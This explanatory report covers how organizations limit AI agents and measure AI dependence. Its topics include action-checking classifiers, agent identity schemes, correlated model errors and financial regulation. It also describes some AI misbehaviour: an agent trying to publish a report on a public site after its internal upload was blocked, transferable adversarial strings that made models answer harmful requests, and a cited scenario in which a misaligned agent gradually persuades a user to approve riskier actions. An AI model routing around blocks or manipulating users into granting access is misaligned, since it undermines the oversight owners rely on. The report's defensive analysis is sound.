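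The test conditions also help explain why agents completed only slightly fewer tasks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and in AgentDojo the researchers let agents use non-sensitive read-only tools freely. A hospital that also had to restrict reading would probably see more tasks fail. Progent also can't stop harm from permitted actions, such as a misleading summary sent to the right person. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

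### Checking each action with another model

Fixed rules cover only what their author thought of. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, instead uses an AI classifier to judge each action as it comes up. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It also compares each action with what the user asked for.

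The classifier considers the circumstances as well as the command. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier checks which changes would be lost. A separate check scans web pages, files and other material for hidden instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

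Anthropic designed auto mode so that it never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when an employee asks for the prohibited action.

After the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The most troublesome sessions therefore go to reviewers who tend to miss dangerous commands, though the sudden return of approval prompts may make them look more carefully.

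Attackers can defeat checks of this kind, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Tying an agent's access to a person

When an agent logs in with a person's password, a bank or shop sees only the person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the service to verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another or give a calendar app access to their flight bookings.

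The user logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The agent gets a token that identifies it and can list its limitations, such as being unable to process video. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the user's and the agent's identities, states what the agent may do, and either expires on a set date or can be cancelled. The service checks all of this before it grants access.

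In the earlier example of an employee who asks an agent to sort invoices, the delegation token would let the agent read invoices. The payment system would reject a payment from the agent, even though the employee could make one.

South and colleagues recommend defining the limits mainly by resource, such as a folder or database, because ordinary software can enforce such limits exactly. A task like "draft a financial report" is much harder to turn into a list of permitted operations. A language model could translate the user's instructions into formal rules for the user to check, but they leave the reliability of that translation to later work. They have not tested their design, and an agent with a valid token could still take a permitted action that is a bad idea.

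#### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a standard for agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper is about how organizations should identify and control agents that can enter their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

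The centre has since published a summary of the comments. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites feedback, which will help the centre decide whether to build a demonstration. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) In October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on NIST's blog. Organizations that can't wait can use NIST's (2026) final guidelines on protecting access tokens, issued in September, which cover part of the problem.

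#### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's government wants the state to record the link between a person and an AI agent. In June, Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a plan to give agents their own ID codes with limited powers, so that people needn't give agents access to everything, according to The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026). On 12 November, the cabinet approved a bill that would amend the Public Information Act and let people register an "agent code", as Teige reported in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026). The bill still needs to pass parliament.

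A shared register would let authorities check on whose behalf an agent is acting, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Estonia's government planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but has narrowed the first stage to one agent for each individual. The experts in that report warned that the scheme could create security risks and fail to meet its goals.

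The narrower version would do little for the retailer, which couldn't register its website agent. It also fits badly with South and colleagues' suggestion that an assistant have separate credentials for work and private life. A code that identifies the agent's owner doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do, so a shop or bank would still need to know what the owner had authorized.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

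If an agent keeps running into limits, its users may switch the protection off, leaving them less safe than looser limits would have. Saltzer and Schroeder had this problem in mind when they made ease of use one of their eight principles. Among Claude Code users, 62% have bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic also says that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

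However, these users were avoiding prompts, and many limits work without them. If the website agent's account lacks permission to delete the order database, the web team sees no prompt and will probably never notice the restriction.

How much useful work a limit prevents depends largely on how precise it is. In the AgentDojo tests, a cruder defence chose the necessary tools at the start and removed all the others. Agents completed fewer tasks with it than with Progent, and it stopped fewer attacks, because it could only allow or forbid a whole tool. CaMeL, another research design, prevents anything the agent reads from changing its plan. Shi and colleagues say this makes the agent less useful, and CaMeL would presumably struggle with a request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks".

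Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes, but those users may have been more productive to begin with. At Gusto, only about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, though the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified. This evidence doesn't settle what happens when an agent works for days on varied jobs under strict rules, where the objection is most plausible.

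An organization can learn which permissions an AI agent is missing by reviewing its blocked actions every week. Suppose a retailer's agent used to work through a developer's login with 300 permissions and now has a more limited account. If the agent repeatedly fails to update a sale banner, the administrator can give it permission to edit banners until the sale ends. Giving back the developer's login would also let the agent update the banner, but it would restore the other 299 permissions too.

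## Measuring what happens when many organizations rely on the same few models

A retailer can restrict its AI agent perfectly and still have no influence over the model behind it, which thousands of other companies may also use. If that model fails, they all have the same problem at the same time, even if each had correctly judged that it could cope with a failure that affected only itself.

### How a model becomes critical without a critical user

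Suppose 50 insurers use the same model to read claims. Each has worked out that if the model stopped for two days, it could hire 20 temporary claims handlers and pay people only slightly late. But all 50 would call the same agencies, which have 200 handlers free between them. That is plenty when one insurer has a problem of its own. If the model stops, the insurers need 1,000 handlers and four out of five posts stay empty. An auditor who inspected the insurers one at a time would approve every plan, because each plan works if no other insurer needs handlers.

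Wrong decisions add up in a similar way. A person wrongly refused a loan by one bank can try another. If ten banks each refuse 2% of good applicants by mistake, and their mistakes are unrelated, practically no good applicant is refused by all ten. If the banks all use the same model, 2% of good applicants are refused by all ten, even though no bank has become less accurate.

Financial markets show early signs of such effects. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Presumably few investors would have called the chatbot critical. But the FSB also cautions, in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the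 Financial Sector* (2025), that there is still little evidence that AI makes markets move together.

Organizations that share a model can all lose the service, get the same wrong answer, or inherit the same security flaw. These failures need different measures and safeguards.

| Failure | Who notices | What to measure | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses the service | Everyone, at once | Suppliers' market shares and the time needed to switch | A substitute that staff have tested |
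| Everyone gets the same wrong answer | Perhaps nobody, because the answers agree | How often different users' errors coincide | Different models or people, and tests with known answers |
| Everyone inherits the same security flaw | Often an attacker first | Which products contain the model or software component | Fast repairs and narrow permissions |

Errors are hardest to discover when organizations share them. A bank that compares its refusals with its competitors' will find that they match, and will probably take this as a sign that it is doing well.

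Models from different companies can also share security flaws. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used freely available models to construct strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. Those models are now outdated, but the experiment showed that an attacker may not need access to a model to find a flaw in it. Different models may also run on the same open-source software, and the FSB notes that financial institutions have little recourse if that software contains a serious bug.

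### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 here. The market has four suppliers, but the smallest adds very little to the index.

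The index depends on which part of the supply chain it measures. Suppose the suppliers with 40% and 20% both rent their computers from the same cloud company, while the other two each use a different one. The shares exposed to a failure at each cloud company are then 60%, 30% and 10%, which raises the index to 0.46, equivalent to about 2.2 equal suppliers. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications people use, and finds that chips are the most concentrated. A bank that buys no chips itself still depends on the chip makers through its cloud supplier.

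A supplier's share also depends on what is counted. In surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. For cloud services, the top three accounted for about three-quarters. These figures come from counting names, so the supplier of a chatbot that helps three people write emails may count as much as the supplier of a system that assesses every loan. Firms rated only 12% of their uses of foundation models as highly material. The surveys can show rising concentration, but they don't measure how much harm losing a supplier would do.

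For outages, a more useful measure is how much the remaining suppliers would have to grow. If a supplier with 40% of the market disappears, the others have to serve two-thirds more demand than before, compared with 11% more if a supplier with 10% disappears. Suppliers may manage an extra 11% within days, but two-thirds more could require chips and data centres that nobody has built.

### Measuring how often errors coincide

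Market shares are a poor measure of how often institutions make the same mistakes. Suppose ten institutions each make a wrong decision 2% of the time. On average, 0.2 of them are wrong about any given case, whether or not they use the same model. But the chance that at least five are wrong about the same case is about 7 in 10 million if their errors are independent, and 2 in 100 if they share one model and always get the same answer. Their average accuracy therefore doesn't show how likely they are to fail together.

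Even a small share of common errors removes most of the protection that independent errors provide. Safety engineers often split a component's failures into those with a common cause and those that happen separately. If one in ten of the institutions' errors has a cause that affects all of them, at least five institutions will be wrong together about 2 times in 1,000. That is a tenth of the risk with a single shared model, but about 2,700 times the risk with independent errors.

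Splitting the institutions between two models can even make some joint failures more likely. The table assumes that each model errs 2% of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | At least five wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all ten | 2% | 2% |
| Two models, five institutions each | 4% | 0.04% |
| Five models, two institutions each | 0.008% | About 3 in a billion |
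| Ten models | 0.00007% | Practically never |

With two models, the failure of either can bring down half the institutions, so a failure of that size is twice as likely as with one model. A regulator worried about half a banking system failing would need more than two models, but adding a second would help a lot if the only concern were total failure.

Measuring how much two systems' errors overlap requires running both on the same cases with known answers. Suppose each gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 4 cases. If both are wrong in 120, joint errors are 30 times as common as independence predicts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used a ratio of this kind in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which examined whether the same people get bad results from every system. A follow-up by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, *Ecosystem-Level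 Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), compared commercial systems within text, images and speech. In each area, the systems all failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. When one system improved, the change mostly helped people whom another system already served correctly.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one disease. A shared algorithm raises a similar worry about rare disasters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also do harm without one, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

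In their model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks them using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still free. The two recruiters make mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

A small example shows what can go wrong. There are three applicants, and the firms care only about hiring the best one. Rankings follow one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models of random error, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, here multiplying its probability by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.45 for the algorithm. The recruiter then ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

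| This firm uses | The other uses its own recruiter | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| The algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.9% chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 44.2% if both had used their own recruiters, and the chance that neither hires that applicant rises from 11.6% to 12.3%. Because the firms share one ranking, an applicant whom the algorithm wrongly puts last is last at both. If they used separate recruiters, the firm that chose second would assess the remaining applicants afresh and might spot someone the first firm had underrated.

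The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm gets better. If each mistake multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.4, the algorithm puts the best applicant first 64% of the time, and two firms that share it miss that applicant 10.3% of the time. The model may also make recruiters look better than they are, because it treats their errors as independent, while real recruiters can have the same training and prejudices. But in the example, each firm would correctly find that the algorithm beats its own staff, and both would be worse off using it, so a firm can't judge the effect of a shared algorithm from that test.

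### Why two suppliers may give one opinion

A natural response is to buy from two suppliers and compare their answers. This works better when their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will agree a third of the time.

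Models from the same company, or with the same internal design, had more errors in common. A buyer could avoid this by choosing unrelated suppliers, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. An organization that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than one that buys a good model and a mediocre one.

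Other work from 2025 supports this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. This makes a second model less useful as a checker, because it may approve a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the first. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, found that models from different companies wrote strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests with many good answers. If hundreds of companies ask different models for a business strategy, many could get much the same one.

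Leaderboard results may overstate how often models make the same mistakes. Some exam questions have one especially plausible wrong option. Some answer keys are incorrect, so accurate models agree on an answer that is marked wrong. These studies also predate the current models. They are a good reason to doubt that two suppliers give independent answers, but a buyer has to measure how often their errors overlap on its own cases.

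In the earlier example, two systems each get 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, including the same 120. Comparing their answers therefore reveals only 80 of the first system's 200 errors and misses the other 60%. If the two systems' errors were independent, the comparison would reveal about 196.

Two suppliers may also sell the same model under different names, or start to do so after the customer signs the contract. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft for consultation, warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A contract should therefore name the model and require notice before the supplier changes it.

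### What financial authorities measure

Financial regulators have studied these problems more systematically than most, because one bank's trouble can quickly become another's. For its October 2025 report, the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. It then proposed indicators, including these:

| Property | Indicators |
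|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI services named in banks' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones; market shares in models, hardware, infrastructure and data |
| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching; cost and performance of alternatives; number of competing suppliers |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI services, and their share of the sector's assets |

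Authorities had made the most progress in counting the institutions that use outside suppliers. A few asked how critical the services were, and they tended to rely on the institutions' own ratings. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily institutions could replace a service. This matters because even a widely used service would pose little risk if every bank could replace it quickly.

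A regulator that relies on each institution's own rating would also overlook the 50 insurers. The FSB defines a critical service by what its failure would do to the institution that uses it, and none of the insurers would put the model on a register of critical services. The FSB's longer list also includes the total number of AI services, critical or not, that depend on one supplier. That count would at least show that all 50 insurers use the same supplier.

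The FSB says that direct measures of correlated behaviour, such as stress test results, don't yet exist. As a substitute, it suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model. That count would show when ten banks use the same model, but not when they use different models that make the same mistakes, which the research on correlated errors suggests is a real possibility.

#### From indicators to recommended practice

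In its June 2026 draft, the FSB says institutions should address these risks by recording their exposure to AI suppliers and the companies behind them, and by asking how suppliers manage their own supply chains. For the most important and risky uses, they should have an exit strategy, such as switching to another supplier or returning to manual work. The FSB also suggests that they explore joint tests with their AI suppliers.

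These practices are voluntary and have little force by themselves. When it published the draft, the FSB (2026) said that it was not setting an international standard and had not designed the practices for the recent risks from the most advanced models. The final version, published on 15 October, added material on AI agents and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

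Exit plans can fail together. If 30 banks all name the same second supplier, it may be unable to take them all on at once. Only a regulator, or somebody else who can see all 30 plans, could notice the problem.

Between the draft and the final version, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. His letter of 31 August is mainly about cyberattacks, which advanced AI could make faster and cheaper. Bailey asked financial institutions to make sure that they can recover from an attack and that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that he also warned that the sector's dependence on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence across the system. He told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026). An ordinary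 continuity plan doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that one firm is in trouble and everyone else can help.

### Regimes for critical suppliers

The European Union and the United Kingdom have gone further and let financial regulators supervise some suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of their technology service contracts. The European supervisory authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt the financial system, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Supervisors can then demand information from critical suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation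 risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other technology, data and telecommunications companies. None is mainly a developer of AI models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral are absent. Supervisors can still reach part of the AI market through the listed companies, because Google and Microsoft develop models and cloud companies sell access to other developers' models. But a bank that buys directly from OpenAI is using a supplier that was not on the list. The authorities revise the list every year, so this could change.

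Britain's rules for "critical third parties" took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then map the resources behind its services, test its plans against severe scenarios and report serious incidents to regulators. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the delay and pressed the government to designate AI and cloud companies.

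Supervision can make a supplier less likely to fail, and the British tests could show how long recovery would take. But supervision doesn't make the supplier easier to replace. It could even make replacement harder, if banks treat a place on the list as an endorsement and move more of their work to the listed companies.

### What it takes to replace a supplier

In 2026, the US Defense Department had to plan how to replace a model that was working well. The department used Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would treat the company as a supply chain risk. Trump and Hegseth still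 allowed the department up to six months to phase Claude out.

The department was better prepared for this than most customers would be. In 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use within hours of the ban. Even so, officials who described Anthropic as a danger to national security thought they might need six months to stop using its models. The episode can't show how long full replacement would have taken, because the six months were a political deadline rather than a measurement, and a federal judge in California blocked the ban in late March while the lawsuit continued. But it does show that a customer can have contracts with other suppliers and still lack a working substitute.

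A customer can lose a model without any technical fault. In a dispute over terms of use, neither a spare data centre nor a second cloud company offering the same model would help. Other causes to plan for include a large price increase, an export ban, a bankruptcy and a developer's decision to retire an old version.

Much of the work of switching models is testing. Suppose a bank uses one model for 60 different tasks, and adapting and testing a replacement takes one specialist three weeks per task. Four specialists would need 45 weeks. If they started with the five tasks whose interruption would do the most harm, they could finish those in about four weeks. Developers regularly retire old models, and their customers have to move to new ones. The bank can get a realistic figure for its own tasks, with little extra work, by recording how long each of these moves takes and what breaks. Moving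 to another company's model will usually take longer, so the figure is a minimum.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, make a sudden loss of access less likely because a developer can't switch off a copy that a bank already has. The FSB thinks such models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers, though it found in 2025 that proprietary models performed better overall and were more widely used. A bank that runs its own copy has to fix security flaws itself, and it is still exposed to the same model mistakes as everyone else who downloaded it.

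### Which safeguards match which failure

A tested substitute protects an organization against losing a service. It should run on a different cloud, and staff should send it a small share of real work all year, perhaps 5%, so they know it will work when they need it. The organization also needs a written promise of capacity, since thousands of other customers may switch to the same substitute at the same time. A substitute helps much less when a model gives many organizations the same wrong answer, because nobody switches until somebody notices the error.

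A rule that requires diversity could help with wrong answers, depending on how it is written. If a regulator tells every bank to use two models, the banks may all choose the same two, leaving the system hardly more diverse than before. A cap on any one supplier's share of the sector's important services would spread the banks more evenly across suppliers. It would also force some banks to use a worse model, and it's unclear how a regulator would decide which banks. Neither rule helps much if the models make the same mistakes. The FSB adds that an institution with too many suppliers may find its systems too complex to manage well.

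Sometimes a person or a simple fixed rule is a better second opinion than another language model. A rule that checks whether an applicant's income covers the repayments is crude, but if it gets the income figure directly from the employer, it won't share a language model's misreading of a payslip.

Joint exercises can reveal conflicts between backup plans that no single organization could see. A regulator could announce that the largest supplier is gone and ask every participant to name its substitute and the capacity it needs. The regulator could quickly add up the answers, and might find that 30 banks are counting on capacity that exists for only five. This exercise tests only for a loss of service. To look for shared errors, the regulator could apply the method of planted errors to the whole sector by sending the same 500 invented loan applications to ten banks. If each bank gets about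 ten wrong and the errors are independent, two banks will seldom have one in common. If all ten banks get the same ten applications wrong, the regulator has found a shared weakness before it has harmed a real applicant.

### Whether a shared model is worth the risk

There is a serious case for sharing a model. A model that many organizations use earns enough money to pay for better training and more security staff, and its users will find its faults sooner. Suppose ten institutions could share a model that errs 1% of the time or use ten independent ones that each err 2% of the time. Sharing would halve the number of errors. If each error does the same harm however many other institutions err at the same time, the institutions should share, even though all ten will sometimes be wrong together.

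The answer changes if a joint failure does enough extra harm. With the shared model, each case carries an expected 0.1 errors and a 1% chance that all ten institutions fail at once. With separate models, it carries an expected 0.2 errors and almost no chance of a joint failure. Sharing is worse if the extra harm from a joint failure exceeds the harm of ten ordinary errors. Spelling mistakes in letters to customers do no extra harm when they happen together. Wrongful loan refusals may well do so, since the applicant has nowhere else to go, and decisions to sell shares in a falling market could do an enormous amount.

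The comparison also assumes that separate models would make independent errors. The more their errors coincide, the less an organization gains by giving up the better model. Research on correlated errors therefore weakens both the case for diversity and the case for trusting a second supplier.

A shared model can also be quicker to fix, because one repair reaches everybody, but a bad update reaches everybody too. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers couldn't start normally and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which disrupted airlines and hospitals for days. A supplier can reduce this danger by sending an update to 1% of its customers first and waiting before sending it to the rest.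 An urgent security repair may not leave time to wait, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw and use it against customers who don't have the new version yet.

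## Putting the three findings together for one organization

No single customer can prevent a failure at a shared supplier, but each can find out how critical its own AI systems are. Suppose a health insurer in the EU has three AI systems. The claims adviser reads requests for expensive treatment and recommends whether to approve each one, and an examiner decides. The payment approver pays small bills, such as those for glasses and dental check-ups, without human involvement and passes questionable bills to an examiner. The IT agent maintains the staff intranet and proposes repairs for an engineer to approve.

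The insurer has collected the documents, planted errors to test its reviewers and listed every permission the systems have.

| | Claims adviser | Payment approver | IT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to decide | None | Up to 500 euros a bill, under a board policy | None |
| Who checks | Examiners, who stopped 15 of 100 planted errors | Auditors, who recheck 2% of payments | An engineer, who stopped 46 of 50 planted errors |
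| What it can do alone | Read claim files | Pay up to 500 euros into an account already on file | Anything an administrator can, on every server |
| Worst plausible failure | Hundreds of patients wrongly refused treatment | Duplicate payments | Loss of all customer records and their backups |
| Time to notice | About 12 weeks | Two days | Minutes |
| Time to reverse | Months, and too late for some patients | A few weeks | Months, if at all |
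| First safeguard | Examiners judge cases before they see the advice | A cap on each day's total | A new account limited to the intranet |

Suppose an update makes the claims adviser misread one clause, so that it recommends refusing 60 valid requests a week. If examiners catch these as often as they caught the planted errors, they correct 9 and refuse the other 51. Appeals arrive slowly and go to different people, so it might take 12 weeks for anyone to see the pattern. By then the insurer will have wrongly refused 612 patients, and some will have gone months without treatment, which it can't undo.

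The first safeguard is practical because refusals are rare. The adviser normally handles 800 requests a week and recommends refusing 80. If examiners saw only those 80 without the recommendation, they would soon realize that the adviser had recommended refusal, so the insurer should mix in 80 requests that the adviser would approve. At half an hour each, the 160 requests would take 80 hours a week, or about three examiners if each has six productive hours a day. A colleague should settle the disagreements. The insurer could also sort the examiners' corrections by type of treatment every Friday. Nine corrections about the same clause in one week would strongly suggest a common cause, and at present nobody looks at them together.

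The payment approver pays about 2,000 bills a day, at an average of 120 euros. If a fault made it pay 100 of them twice, the insurer would lose 12,000 euros a day. The auditors would have a 98% chance of rechecking at least one duplicate by the end of the second day, and the insurer could deduct most of the money from later payments. A fraudster who submitted thousands of bills for 499 euros could do more damage. The approver normally pays out 240,000 euros a day, so a daily cap of 300,000 would limit the excess to about 60,000.

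The IT agent is much like the maintenance agent described earlier. Its engineer is the best reviewer in the company, but the agent can delete the customer records without the engineer's approval. Everybody would notice within minutes, but nobody could restore the records if the backups were gone too. The insurer should fix this first, since an administrator can replace the account in an afternoon, while the examiners' new routine will take weeks to set up.

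### Why the scores shouldn't be averaged

A manager with many systems will want to turn such findings into numbers. Suppose the insurer scores each route by the harm a failure could do through it before anyone corrected the failure. A score of 0 means almost no harm, 1 means small and quickly repaired, 2 means serious but repairable, and 3 means serious and impossible to repair fully.

| System | Formal authority | Dependence | Access | Average | Highest |
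|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adviser | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Payment approver | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IT agent | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The three systems have the same average score, although two of them could do lasting harm and the payment approver couldn't. Averaging is misleading here because a low score in one area doesn't make up for a high score in another. The adviser's lack of write access, for example, doesn't help a patient whose treatment an examiner has refused on its advice. Multiplying the scores would be even worse, because the two dangerous systems would get 0 and the payment approver would rank highest.

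The highest score is a better guide than the average to which system needs attention. If a system scores 3 on two routes and the insurer deals with one, the highest score correctly stays at 3 because the other route remains, whereas the average would fall and suggest progress. The insurer still needs all three scores to choose a safeguard, because the highest score alone doesn't show which route is responsible.

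Scoring systems one at a time can miss risks created by the connections between them. Suppose the claims adviser also labels some requests as routine and passes them to the payment approver. Neither system looks worse on its own, but a wrong label now leads to a payment without anyone checking it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a similar problem under the EU AI Act by treating several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The draft extends this to groups of agents that act together. The insurer would do well to score connected systems as one, whether or not the law requires it.

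### Safeguards on the wrong route

Some remedies that seem sensible would change nothing at this insurer. The board would gain nothing by giving examiners a veto over the claims adviser, because they already have one and use it on 15% of the errors. The adviser has no write access for the security team to remove. Having a second engineer review the IT agent's proposals would help as little here as with the maintenance agent, because the IT agent can delete the records without proposing anything.

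A misplaced remedy can also do damage. If the board required an examiner's signature on every small bill, two examiners would have to sign 2,000 a day. They would soon sign without reading. The insurer might then drop the audit, reasoning that a person now approves each payment, and lose the check that finds a fault within two days.

Before paying for a safeguard, the insurer can work through the worst failure again on paper with the safeguard in place. If examiners have a veto, the adviser's faulty update still leads to 612 wrongful refusals over 12 weeks, whereas if the IT agent has a limited account, the worst it can do is wreck the intranet. A safeguard that changes neither the harm nor the time addresses the wrong route to criticality, even if it is good in general.

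### How one route leads to another

An assessment describes a system on one day, but a system that is critical in one way can easily become critical in another. The claims adviser shows how this could happen.

After a year, a manager notices that examiners follow the adviser in 97% of cases. Their signatures seem to add only delay, so the board lets the adviser settle requests of up to 2,000 euros alone. This makes official what was already happening. But the 97% is poor evidence for the board's decision, because it doesn't measure how often the adviser was right.

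Staff shortages push in the same direction. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good system for managing risk. This was one official's view, and an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke at the same conference in favour of keeping humans in the loop. Still, an office that has already lost the staff will find Rojas's argument hard to resist.

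The adviser needs write access to the payment system to use its new authority to settle requests. The quickest solution is to give it the kind of account that examiners have, which allows payments of up to 50,000 euros, even though nobody decided that the adviser should be able to spend that much.

The adviser can then end up doing more than it was formally authorized to do. In a busy month, a team leader lets it clear a backlog of requests of up to 5,000 euros. It goes well, so the arrangement stays, and nobody tells the board. Examiners stop looking at requests of that size, and in a year's time their habit will be an argument for raising the official limit. The adviser once scored 3 on only one route, but now scores 3 on all of them.

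This sequence is a conjecture. Each step happens on its own in real organizations, but that doesn't show how often one leads to the next. The insurer can easily check for it by comparing three figures every few months: the limit in the policy (2,000 euros), the largest request the adviser has settled alone (5,000), and the most its account can pay (50,000). If they differ, somebody should either lower the larger ones or ask the board to raise the limit.

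Reliance can also lead to access without a formal grant. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They leave open how anyone would detect this. An honest agent could get the same result by accident if it asked for one more permission when the user was tired.

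### What four official definitions would catch

Governments have their own definitions of critical, high-risk or important software. Each definition covers only some of the ways an AI system can become critical. The insurer may find it useful to know which ones, because a system that falls outside a definition can still be dangerous.

#### Critical software in the US

A 2021 US executive order required NIST to define critical software in a way that reflected, among other things, the level of privilege or access the software needs and the potential for harm if an attacker took it over, according to NIST's *Critical Software Definition* (2021). The resulting definition, which Security Boulevard (2021) quotes, has five attributes, including running with elevated privilege, having privileged access to networks or computers, and controlling access to data. Software is critical if it has at least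 one of them or directly depends on a component that does, so NIST doesn't average the attributes either.

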